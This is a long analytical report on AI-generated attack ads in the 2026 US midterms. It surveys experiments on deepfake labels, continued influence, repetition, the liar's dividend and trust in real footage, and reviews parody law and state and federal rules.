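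By the standard of the MediaScience test, the NRSC was right to use words instead of an icon and to keep them on screen for nearly the whole ad. But the type is so small and faint that the timing hardly matters, and the notice is least visible during the fake speech, when viewers most need it. Farid, who examines fakes for a living, told Dale, "I didn't notice when I first looked at the video." Most people scrolling on a phone presumably didn't notice it either.

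The NRSC had little to gain from a clearer notice. In Brennen's experiment, a label harmed the attacker without helping the target. The harm might have been smaller for the NRSC, because it is a party committee that isn't on any ballot, and the Republicans had not yet chosen their nominee in March. Still, a sponsor that expects a visible label to lower trust in its ad has a good reason to make the label hard to see.

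The narrator probably does more to warn viewers than the mark does. He calls the video a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and the end, which people can hear without looking at the screen. The phrase identifies the video as a performance, but because a reading is normally faithful to a text, it also encourages viewers to think that every word comes from Talarico. Most of the words do, but not "So true. So true", which the fake Talarico adds after a tweet about radicalized white men, or "oh, I love this one too."

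A larger "AI generated" mark would therefore have corrected only one of the mistakes viewers could make. They would have learned that Talarico never sat for this video, but not that someone else wrote the remarks between the tweets. The Michigan wording, which states that the speech did not occur, would have come closer, but it might also have led people to doubt the real tweets. It would have been better to show each tweet and its date on the screen as the fake Talarico read it, so that viewers could see that the admiring comments had no source.

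## Can an ad that viewers know is fake still change their opinion of a candidate?

It probably can, at least for a while. In several experiments, people thought worse of someone after watching a fake video of them, even when they doubted the video or knew it was fake. But these videos showed invented confessions and extremist speeches, not parodies. In one study that followed viewers for several days, most of the effect had faded by the end. Nobody appears to have shown that a clearly fake ad changed votes in 2026.

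### Belief, feeling and vote

In October, the Republican Party's campaign committee for House races paid for an ad that seems to use AI to show Jamie Ager, a Democratic candidate in western North Carolina, hosting a "drag queen barn dance". According to *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust* (Bitzer, 2026), the ad appears to be based on a Breitbart article about a 2019 costume festival at Ager's farm. The festival's organizers encouraged people to come in fairy wings or a Darth Vader helmet.

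A viewer who can tell that the pictures are AI-generated might still conclude that Ager once held such a dance. Another might not believe that but find Ager more ridiculous than before. Either viewer might vote differently as a result, or might vote for the same party as always.

Experiments often measure whether people find a fake credible, rather than whether it changes their opinion of a candidate. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann distinguishes credibility from whether a misleading image leaves people with a false belief, and notes that researchers know little about the latter. They know even less about how fakes affect votes, because most experiments end with a questionnaire.

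### Continued influence

Continued influence is the effect false information has on people's reasoning after they learn it is false. Alfano and colleagues give the example of someone who reads on a poster that a politician lied about taking bribes, and later learns that the politician refused them. They argue that even after a correction, a trace of the original claim usually stays in memory and affects how the person takes in new information.

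The research they cite supports this for corrected claims. In a typical experiment, people read a news-style report, learn that one detail was wrong, and then answer questions about what happened. Many still rely on the wrong detail, partly because it explained something and the correction offered no other explanation. But these participants believed the detail at first, whereas someone watching an obvious parody may never believe it. The findings therefore apply better to a claim inside a parody, such as the barn dance, than to the parody as a whole.

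In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky of the University of Bristol warned people before the video started, which is closer to what viewers of a labeled ad experience. In their first experiment, 175 Americans watched a one-minute video that looked secretly filmed in a bar. Of these, 75 read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", then watched a deepfake in which a fictional local official named John Carter admitted taking a bribe. The other 100 got no warning and saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

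Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with zero meaning "impossible to say". The warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the comparison group −0.40, a difference of almost one standard deviation. The warned viewers also thought Carter less suitable for a public position, by a similar margin.

The second experiment, with 275 people, included a group who saw the deepfake without a warning. They rated Carter's guilt at 2.14, compared with 0.62 for those who got the specific warning and −0.29 for those who couldn't hear the confession. The specific warning removed a little over 60 percent of the video's effect. In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating meat. The AI-generated version of her had much the same effect as the face-swapped version of Carter.

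The researchers also asked people to explain their answers. The table shows how many thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Confession inaudible | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Warned, and believed it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 12.0% | Not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 2 (bribe) | 10.4% | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% |
| 3 (eating meat) | Not tested | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

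The last column is the most relevant to clearly fake ads. People who said the video was a deepfake relied on the video almost as often as warned viewers in general, so the result isn't explained by viewers not believing the warning. The groups are small, though, at 52, 47 and 30 people, and the second includes some who were warned only that deepfakes exist.

A bigger problem is that Carter was fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may therefore have treated the confession as part of the story, much as filmgoers consider a character guilty of crimes they have watched him commit. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this, but the researchers could not rule it out. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter, and some may have reasoned that nobody would bother to fake a confession by an innocent official. The effect should be smaller for a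 real Senate candidate, because voters usually know more about him and know that the people who paid for the ad want him to lose.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* is a study of a fake witness who accuses somebody else of a crime. It suggests that giving viewers more reasons to distrust the person on screen may not make a deepfake warning more effective.

A thorough explanation afterward may work better. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), researchers showed 443 people fabricated scandals about politicians, and some later "remembered" the events. The targets included Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text*. In some cases, people's stated intention to vote for the politician fell by as much as 20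 percent. The researchers then told participants what they had done, and a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. This suggests that a fake's influence doesn't have to last. But the explanation came from the people who had made the fakes, and a campaign is unlikely to do the same for its own ad.

### Disliking a candidate without believing the video

An ad could also change how viewers feel about a candidate without making them believe anything false. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure do something bad in a video they know is synthetic "might still have negative emotions about them as a result".

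To support a similar claim, Alfano and colleagues cite research showing that people remember negative and emotional information better. This research is good evidence about memory, but it only weakly supports a claim about persuasion. Someone could remember James Talarico's musical number for years because it was funny and think no less of him.

The best evidence on feelings comes from *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues. According to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026), the researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and questioned them three times within a week. Some participants watched a genuine political speech. Others watched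 a manipulated one, in which the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathize with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol, or the moderate Dutch politician Sybrand Buma seemed to attack immigrants.

People in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, but still thought worse of Pelosi and Buma after watching the fakes. Ratings fell most among people who had liked the politician beforehand, mostly because opponents' ratings were already so low. The fakes did not change participants' broader politics, and the Americans, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

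Some participants also read a fact-check immediately after the video. It made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not improve their opinion of the politician. By the end of the week, however, the negative feelings had largely faded on their own.

These averages don't prove that the same people disbelieved the video and disliked its target. If one viewer in five had believed the Pelosi video completely and the other four had ignored it, her average rating would still have fallen. The fact-check result counts against this explanation, because if it were right, reputations should have recovered as belief dropped. Clark and Lewandowsky also found an effect when they looked only at people who knew the video was fake. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that feelings can change even when viewers don't believe the footage.

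Another experiment shows that a fake doesn't have to be credible to hurt its target. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) tested deepfakes of a prominent Democrat on 1,187 people in the same two countries. Viewers found the plausible version substantially more credible, but the implausible versions did more damage to the politician. This is probably because implausible statements are often also more outrageous, so the experiment doesn't show that being obviously fake makes a deepfake more harmful.

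These videos were all serious, including the one of a fake Pelosi, whereas the midterm parodies had costumes, songs and excavators. Ridicule might have a more lasting effect on opinions of a candidate than a fake speech does, or viewers might enjoy the joke and forget it. Clark and Lewandowsky avoided satirical deepfakes partly because they weren't sure that reactions to satire would carry over to serious fakes, and it is just as uncertain whether reactions to serious fakes carry over to satire. A direct test would show one group a parody of a real candidate, another group an unrelated ad and a third the same accusation as plain text, then ask each group separate questions about facts, feelings and voting intentions. No such test of the 2026 ads seems to exist.

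### Does repetition help?

Alfano and colleagues base their point about repeated claims on the illusory truth effect, in which people find familiar statements easier to take in and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. They cite research going back to 1977, but concede that repetition doesn't explain all of propaganda's power and that researchers still have to establish how it combines with other influences.

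Pennycook and colleagues, whose 2018 study the slopaganda paper cites, found that repetition made invented news headlines seem more accurate, even when they were labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. But repetition did not make completely implausible statements, such as the claim that the earth is a perfect square, seem more accurate. This suggests that repeating the ad would not convince Texans that Talarico sang in a dress on a hillside, though it could still make them more inclined to accept the song's claims about his views on medical treatment for children.

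The Amsterdam researchers tested repetition by showing some people the deepfake twice. According to Petrova, the second viewing made the Americans think even less of Pelosi but did not make the video more believable. Repetition may therefore affect feelings more than beliefs, which would hurt the targets of clearly fake ads. Randall Harp has a similar worry about the cumulative effect of manipulated images. But two viewings in a survey are very different from the dozens that a television campaign can deliver, and viewers may tire of an ad long before it stops running.

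### Do AI fakes work better than ordinary attacks?

Early research gave little reason to think deepfakes were especially powerful. In the fall of 2020, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran two experiments with 5,724 Americans. In the first, people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news stories. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds included an ordinary attack ad or no fake news. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reported that the deepfake was no more deceptive than the other fakes.

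Deepfake video had no clear advantage over the skit, which is the closest of these to a traditional parody. That result is relevant to the birthday-party ad against Sherrod Brown, which could have used a lookalike actor instead. The comparison is old, though, and video generators have improved greatly since 2020.

Dobber and colleagues (2021) made a deepfake of a Dutch politician for *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes*. Participants who watched it liked him less than a comparison group did, but on average their opinion of his party stayed about the same. The later study with Irish politicians found that deepfakes could damage a politician, but not consistently more than a few lines of text could.

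A 2026 experiment at Utah Valley University used newer fakes. Researchers asked 632 people how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, showed each of them a real or AI-generated video arguing for or against it, and asked again. The real and fake videos did not differ significantly in how much they changed opinions, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). But almost 60 percent of those who saw a fake thought it was real, so this is mainly evidence about fakes that people don't recognize. The study also had only about 160 people per video, so it could have missed a modest difference between real and fake.

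If AI attacks work about as well as ordinary ones, they probably persuade very few people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (*Science Advances*, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Attack ads did no better than positive ones, and the effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

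By contrast, a single fake confession moved opinions of John Carter by nearly a full standard deviation. Much of the difference must come from how little people knew about him, whereas almost everyone has an opinion of a presidential candidate by the fall. Ads that are clearly fake might therefore have more effect in a state legislative race, where voters may know nothing about a candidate beyond what the ad shows them.

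### Can the ad hurt its sponsor?

The New York University experiment on disclaimers suggests that such an ad can change opinions, since the label hurt the attacker rather than the target. According to Axios, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks Ken Paxton ran a similar risk with his AI ad about Talarico's religious views and would probably have been better off "just letting the quotes speak for themselves".

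Democrats were betting that the AI ads would cause a backlash against the whole Republican Party. In October, *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (Political Wire, 2026) quoted a Washington Post report that Democrats were presenting the ads as typical of a party that "doesn't care about the truth". *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a national survey for the consultants' foundation found voters uneasy about the uses of AI they see most directly.

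But voters may disapprove of a technique and still support those who use it. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, studied this with more than 7,600 Americans in 2024. In their first survey, 68 percent said that using deepfakes to attack an opponent violated the norms of campaigning. For a later experiment, they recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents and told some of them about deceptive AI use by candidates of one party. Democrats and Republicans saw their own side's deceptive AI use as a violation but did not rate their party any lower. Independents did not penalize either party.

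Reading about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns did make people more opposed to AI itself. In another of the experiments, 38 percent of those who read about such uses supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing. A party could therefore keep whatever benefit a deceptive ad brought while the AI industry took some of the blame.

The two sets of results are compatible. Brennen's participants watched an ad from a fictional county candidate, so the label was one of the few things they knew about him. Jungherr and colleagues used short written descriptions and asked about the national parties, on which most Americans made up their minds long ago. Voters' familiarity with a 2026 Senate candidate is somewhere between the two. A backlash is most likely when the sponsor is little known and the label is easy to see. According to Campaigns &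 Elections, the consultants' foundation found that viewers paid more attention to its mock ad once the disclaimer appeared, but examined it more critically.

### What the 2026 results can't show

After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists were still learning how to use AI in ads after heavy losses. Talarico, one of the campaign's most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas.

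Talarico's victory doesn't show that the deepfakes failed, because he was running in a good year for Democrats and might have won by more, or by less, without them. The Republican congressman Thomas Massie lost his primary in Kentucky in May after an AI video showed him checking into a hotel with the Democratic congresswomen Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar, hands clasped, while a narrator called it "worse than adultery". Small text described the ad as satirical, and The Fulcrum called the scenario cartoonish. Massie's defeat doesn't show that the video worked either, because the race cost $32.6 million and the video was only one of many attacks on him.

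Polls can't settle the question either. In the Scripps News poll, voters who said AI ads had fooled them were reporting what Rafferty described as confusion, not a change of vote. In a March Marist survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85 percent of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, but that is a prediction about the campaign, made eight months before the election.

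A field experiment would be much more informative. A sponsor could show an AI ad to randomly chosen households on a streaming service, show a conventional ad with the same message to others, and survey both groups later. Campaigns may have run tests like this privately, but no results from 2026 appear to be public.

### How a small effect could matter in a close race

Alfano and colleagues argue that even tiny effects can change an election when they reach enough people. A made-up example shows when this would be true. Suppose two million people vote in a two-candidate Senate race. Without the ad, its target would win by 10,000 votes, or half a percentage point. The ad reaches 60 percent of voters, or 1.2 million people. Each voter who switches from the target to the opponent changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one.

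The switching rates below are illustrations, not estimates. Each is a net rate, after subtracting any viewers who switched to the targeted candidate because the ad annoyed them.

| Viewers who switch (net) | Voters who switch | Change in the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 2,400 | Target wins by 7,600 |
| 0.4% | 4,800 | 9,600 | Target wins by 400 |
| 0.5% | 6,000 | 12,000 | Target loses by 2,000 |

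The ad would change the winner if it moved slightly more than one viewer in 240. In a race decided by four points, it would have to move more than one in 30, which is hard to imagine any single ad doing.

If half of the 0.5 percent effect faded before people voted, as the Amsterdam results suggest it might, the target would win by 4,000 votes. The margin would be the same if the 6,000 voters stayed home instead of switching, because each would then change it by one vote instead of two.

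These figures are for the effect of the whole ad, not just the part due to AI. If a conventional attack would have moved 0.4 percent of viewers and the AI version moved 0.5 percent, AI would have changed the margin by only 2,400 votes. That would decide the outcome of this race, but only because the conventional ad would already have brought the candidates within 400 votes of each other.

Researchers would struggle to detect an effect this small. They would need more than 150,000 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a change of half a percentage point by asking how people planned to vote. Asking the same people before and after the ad would reduce the number needed considerably, but it would still be far larger than the few hundred in most deepfake experiments.

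## Does a flood of fake ads weaken trust in real footage?

Fake ads may slightly weaken trust in real footage, but nobody appears to have measured the effect of the 2026 ads. In experiments, people doubted real videos more after reading a warning about deepfakes or watching a series of AI clips. Politicians can also gain support by falsely calling a true story fake, although this works less reliably when the scandal is on video.

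Nate Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios that he worries less about AI media duping people than about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. That excuse works only if the public finds it plausible. A season of fake ads could make it more plausible by leaving viewers suspicious of all video, even if none of the ads fools anyone.

### Do fakes make people doubt real video?

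Even a warning can make people doubt what they see. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments run in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some also read a warning, above the video, that computers can make people appear to say things they never said.

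The warning made people more suspicious of both versions and no better at telling them apart. Among those who saw the deepfake, the share who thought it was fake rose from 24.2 to 35.4 percent. The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose. Ternovski and colleagues found that the same warning made people more likely to think this clip was fake and changed the policies they associated with Romney.

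However, viewers could reasonably have taken a warning directly above a video as a hint about that video, so the experiments are weaker evidence that people carry suspicion over to the next thing they watch. In the Amsterdam experiment with the fake Nancy Pelosi, media literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect, according to Petrova.

A more recent experiment comes closer to what a voter sees in a feed full of labeled AI ads. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), some of the 100 participants first watched clearly labeled AI-generated videos, while the rest watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgment. This is the most direct evidence that openly fake material can weaken belief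 in real footage. But the sample was small, and the real videos came right after the AI ones, so the doubt might not have lasted until the next day.

Researchers often cite an older British experiment as evidence that deepfakes reduce trust in news. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people a deepfake of Barack Obama calling Donald Trump a crude name. Two groups saw short clips that looked like a real speech, and a third saw the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele voiced it. When asked whether Obama had ever used the insult, 35 to 37 percent of those who saw the short clips said they didn't know, compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the full video. Only about 16 percent of all participants believed he had said it.

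People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. But the short clips lowered trust by only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale by making people unsure, and average trust was almost the same in all three groups. The study also had no comparison group that saw no deepfake. In *New article*, Chadwick (2020) complained that a Washington Post headline had somewhat misrepresented the findings.

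Labels on AI images may partly counteract the doubt. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users six AI images and six real photographs for *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. Participants who saw labels on three of the AI images were slightly more likely than the others to believe that the real photographs showed actual events, with an increase of 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in the unlabeled AI images rose less, and that increase could have been chance. These results are more encouraging than the finding by Höltervennhoff and colleagues that labels made people worse at rejecting false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. They do not contradict Wolf's experiment, because all the German participants saw AI images and only the labels differed.

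### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine footage as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term in 2019. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022, using written reports as well as video.

Each participant learned of a real incident in which one of four politicians said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. In four of the experiments, a comparison group read no response.

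When the scandal appeared in writing, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of those who read no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read either claim. Even people from the other party became less hostile.

These claims were less effective against video. In February 2021, neither helped a politician whom participants had watched making the remarks. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while stressing uncertainty still had no clear effect. Over the same period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent. Greater awareness may explain the change, but the second experiment also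 came just after an election, when people may have been more willing to back their party.

Schiff and colleagues did not vary how much fake material people had seen, so their results can't show that a flood of AI ads makes the excuse more effective. A claim of misinformation did not work significantly better than a simple denial, which politicians were using long before AI. In another experiment, they found that a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

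Video may offer less protection now than it did in 2022. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested 182 people in Germany in early 2024 for *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and was told to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologized or called the video a deepfake.

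| Politician | Response | Leadership rating (1–7) | Belief that the video was manipulated (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dade Phelan, Texas | Apology | 2.97 | 4.09 |
| Dade Phelan, Texas | Deepfake claim | 4.39 | 5.21 |
| Robin Comey, Connecticut | Apology | 3.01 | 3.32 |
| Robin Comey, Connecticut | Deepfake claim | 4.07 | 4.12 |

Both politicians got higher leadership ratings when they lied about the video than when they apologized, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the lie. Apologizing for being drunk at work probably lowers a politician's rating on its own, and no group saw the politician stay silent. Grohmann and colleagues could trace only about a sixth of the gap to people thinking the video was fake.

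On the manipulation scale, 4 meant "undecided", so people were on average undecided about the Phelan video even after reading an apology for what it showed. They were watching an unfamiliar politician in a foreign language, and the researchers had just given them a definition of deepfakes, but the video clearly did not convince them that it was real. American voters usually know more about a candidate, but they also have a party to defend.

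### Did any candidate use the excuse in 2026?

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a 2026 midterm candidate calling genuine footage fake. The best-known American statement of this excuse is from Donald Trump, who said at a news conference in September 2025, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI" (Rodriguez-Feo Vileira, 2025, *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him*). The remark shows that Trump understood the excuse, but not that he or anyone else used it in the midterms.

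A milder version occurred in Texas. National Republicans released a fake "dramatic reading" of James Talarico's real tweets, and his spokesperson responded by complaining about deepfakes. The complaint was fair but didn't address what the tweets said. By presenting real tweets in a fake performance, the Republicans had given Talarico a truthful reason to dismiss the ad.

FiftyPlusOne suggested that an AI ad could also weaken later ads, because voters who distrust it may be harder to convince when a more credible ad makes the same claim. Suppose a voter sees Ken Paxton's AI video about Genesis and later hears a recording of Talarico saying in 2021 that God is nonbinary. The voter could easily mistake the recording for part of the same fake. Distrust of a fake ad could therefore hurt the sponsor's own real evidence first, though nobody appears to have tested this.

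The public can also reject real footage without a politician's prompting. In January 2021, some of Trump's supporters suggested that a video of him conceding the 2020 election was a deepfake, according to Ternovski and colleagues. In Gabon, after suspicions spread that a video of the president was fake, soldiers who attempted a coup cited the video as part of their motivation. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* reported that forensic analysts never found any manipulation. In March 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a "proof of life" video amid doubts about what was real, according to a New York Times report cited in *Liar's dividend* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The doubts in Gabon and Israel hurt or inconvenienced leaders instead of protecting them, so general doubt doesn't only benefit liars in power.

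Real footage still has influence. WITNESS's *It's Getting Harder but Not Impossible to Film, Verify and Preserve* (2026) describes recordings of killings and abuses that contradicted official statements and forced political and institutional responses.

### Worry, fatigue and faith in institutions

Persily also told Axios that Americans are losing confidence in what "elite institutions" present as true, and that AI makes this worse. He thinks people who consume more artificial media may become less able to tell true from false and may care less about the difference.

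The loss of faith is real, but the experiments don't show that fakes or false deepfake claims add to it. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that a false claim of fakery significantly lowered trust in the media compared with silence or, in the German study, an apology. But only 23 to 33 percent of the Americans who read no such claim trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Each participant also saw at most a few such claims, whereas Persily describes years of exposure.

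Sarah Kreps of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute is more concerned about fatigue. She told Axios that constant vigilance can become "tiring", which leads people to assume that content is fake until proven otherwise. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* offers a little support for the idea that suspicion takes effort. It suggests that people trying to detect AI search a video for anomalies that would confirm their expectations. But the study tracked eye movements and did not measure tiredness, and nobody has shown that voters worn out by fake ads stop trusting real ones.

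Polls mostly measure how worried people are. Respondents to the March Marist survey made a prediction about misinformation, and other polls collected by FiftyPlusOne are about AI in general. In a May survey by Siena and The New York Times, 16 percent of registered voters called AI mostly good and 35 percent called it mostly bad. None of these questions measured whether people had rejected a genuine video. A worried voter might check a clip more carefully, ignore it or believe it anyway.

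### Caution or cynicism?

Some extra doubt is reasonable, because if more of the videos people see are fake, they should be less sure of any one of them before checking. An obvious fake could be an easy way to learn this. A voter who has seen a parody video of a senator singing show tunes knows that software can copy a senator's face.

The British experiment gives this view some support, because fewer people were uncertain after seeing the full Obama video. But that video explained the trick, which a campaign parody rarely does, and it didn't reduce the share who believed the insult was real. Most Americans had also heard of deepfakes by late 2022, so they probably learned little from the 2026 ads about what is possible, though they may have learned how good the fakes had become.

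Doubt is useful only if people direct it mainly at fakes. The DF26 volunteers caught about half of the AI clips but also called about a quarter of the real ones fake. At those rates, if 10 of 100 clips were AI-made, they would catch about five fakes and wrongly reject about 22 real clips. About four in five of the clips they called fake would be real. People are probably less quick to call a clip fake when nobody is testing them, but when most footage is real, a habit of doubt can lead them to reject more real clips than fakes.

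To separate caution from cynicism, researchers therefore have to measure belief in both real and fake material. Few of these experiments did.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Doubt about real material | Doubt about fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovski and colleagues | Warning about deepfakes | Rose | Rose |
| Wolf and colleagues | Disclosed AI videos | Rose | Not tested afterward |
| Grohmann and colleagues | False deepfake claim | Rose | Not tested |
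| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Labels on some AI images | Fell slightly | Rose for labeled images only |

The warning made people more suspicious in general, while the labels helped them distinguish real images from fakes, probably because a label identifies a particular image instead of leaving viewers to guess. Training may help too. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. But someone who calls every video fake will also spot every deepfake, so it matters just as much how training affects people's judgments of real videos.

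Outside experiments, people may judge a video without examining it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyzed comments on an AI-generated recording that circulated during Sudan's war. Only 10.3 percent mentioned AI, while 37 percent expressed distrust of the source. Many commenters were right to reject the recording, but they rejected it because it conflicted with their politics. The same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording from the other side.

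Campaigns could make real footage easier to verify. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology says they should watermark their authentic videos, images and press releases. Watermarks would help a candidate disown a fake speech. They would do much less against the liar's dividend, because the most damaging recordings usually come from an opponent or a bystander with a phone, and the candidate has no reason to vouch for those.

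## Where does the law draw the line between parody and deception?

US courts protect a parody of a public figure when no reasonable person would take it as stating actual facts. Nobody has settled how that test applies to realistic AI campaign ads, and Congress has passed no law on them. About 31 states have written their own rules. Federal judges have held California's and Hawaii's unconstitutional, and have stopped officials in Montana and Vermont from enforcing theirs against particular people.

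The range of ads makes them hard for states to regulate. A rule broad enough to cover a believable fake speech can easily also cover an obvious parody, such as James Talarico singing show tunes, and political satire has some of the strongest protection in American law. Many political lies are also strongly protected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) reviewed state deepfake laws and found that *Alvarez* gives false political speech strong protection against them.

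States can still punish fraud and defamation, because those lies do definite harm to someone. When a state restricts other speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than necessary. Judges have readily accepted that honest elections are a compelling interest, but the deepfake laws have failed because they were not narrowly tailored.

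### The parody test

The main precedent is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had published a mock liqueur ad in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The ad carried a small-print disclaimer that it was not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no one could reasonably understand the ad as describing actual facts about him, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

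The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot win damages for such a publication without showing that it contained a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Lawyers call this state of mind "actual malice", though it does not require spite. The "reasonable person" part of the test comes from the jury's finding, which the Court accepted.

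The test easily protects John Cornyn's "Love Shack" video. Nobody would think its animation of Ken Paxton driving his mistresses to a party shows a real event. The song implies that he was unfaithful and corrupt, and an implied claim can count as a statement of fact. But Paxton would have to prove that the claim was false and that Cornyn's campaign knew it was false or didn't care whether it was. He would have little chance, because an impeachment and a divorce filing are on the public record.

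A lifelike picture doesn't necessarily change the legal result. Shamy (2026), in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics*, describes another Cornyn ad from the primary, in which a deepfake of his rival Wesley Hunt parades with a tiny Pomeranian above the tagline "That dog don't hunt." The ad's message that Hunt is weak is an opinion. A viewer might wrongly conclude that he owned a Pomeranian, but that belief could hardly damage his reputation.

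Mike Collins's video of Jon Ossoff is much harder to classify. The fake senator speaks in an ordinary setting and says he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Some reasonable viewers would take this as a joke written by his opponents, but others might take it as a real gaffe, since politicians do make them. To those viewers, the video makes a factual claim that Ossoff said this. Collins's campaign knew he hadn't, so Ossoff could prove knowledge of falsity more easily than most libel plaintiffs. The campaign could answer that it never expected anyone to believe the line. The legal test is also based on how one reasonable person would understand the video, whereas the volunteers in DF26 split almost evenly over whether AI clips of people speaking were real.

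At least one candidate, Democrat Rebecca Cooke, threatened to sue for defamation. *Cooke calls Van Orden's AI deepfake videos defamatory, threatens legal action* (Epperson, 2026) reports that her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, posted several videos that used her face and voice. She made the threat a month before the election, and a defamation case normally takes far longer than that. Even a candidate with a strong claim would probably win too late to influence the vote, which is a large part of why states wanted faster rules.

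### What federal and state rules cover

No federal law requires a campaign to disclose that it used AI. In 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write AI rules and pointed instead to an existing ban on candidates fraudulently claiming to speak for an opponent. That ban covers federal candidates and their agents, not super PACs, and an ad that names its real sponsor may not violate it.

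The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters, also claimed authority over AI in political ads. Burniston (2025), a law review article on the dispute between the two agencies, notes that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, limits what either can do. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a new AI rule based on an old election or broadcasting law would be easier to challenge. In June, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that Democrats wanted to require disclosure if they retook Congress.

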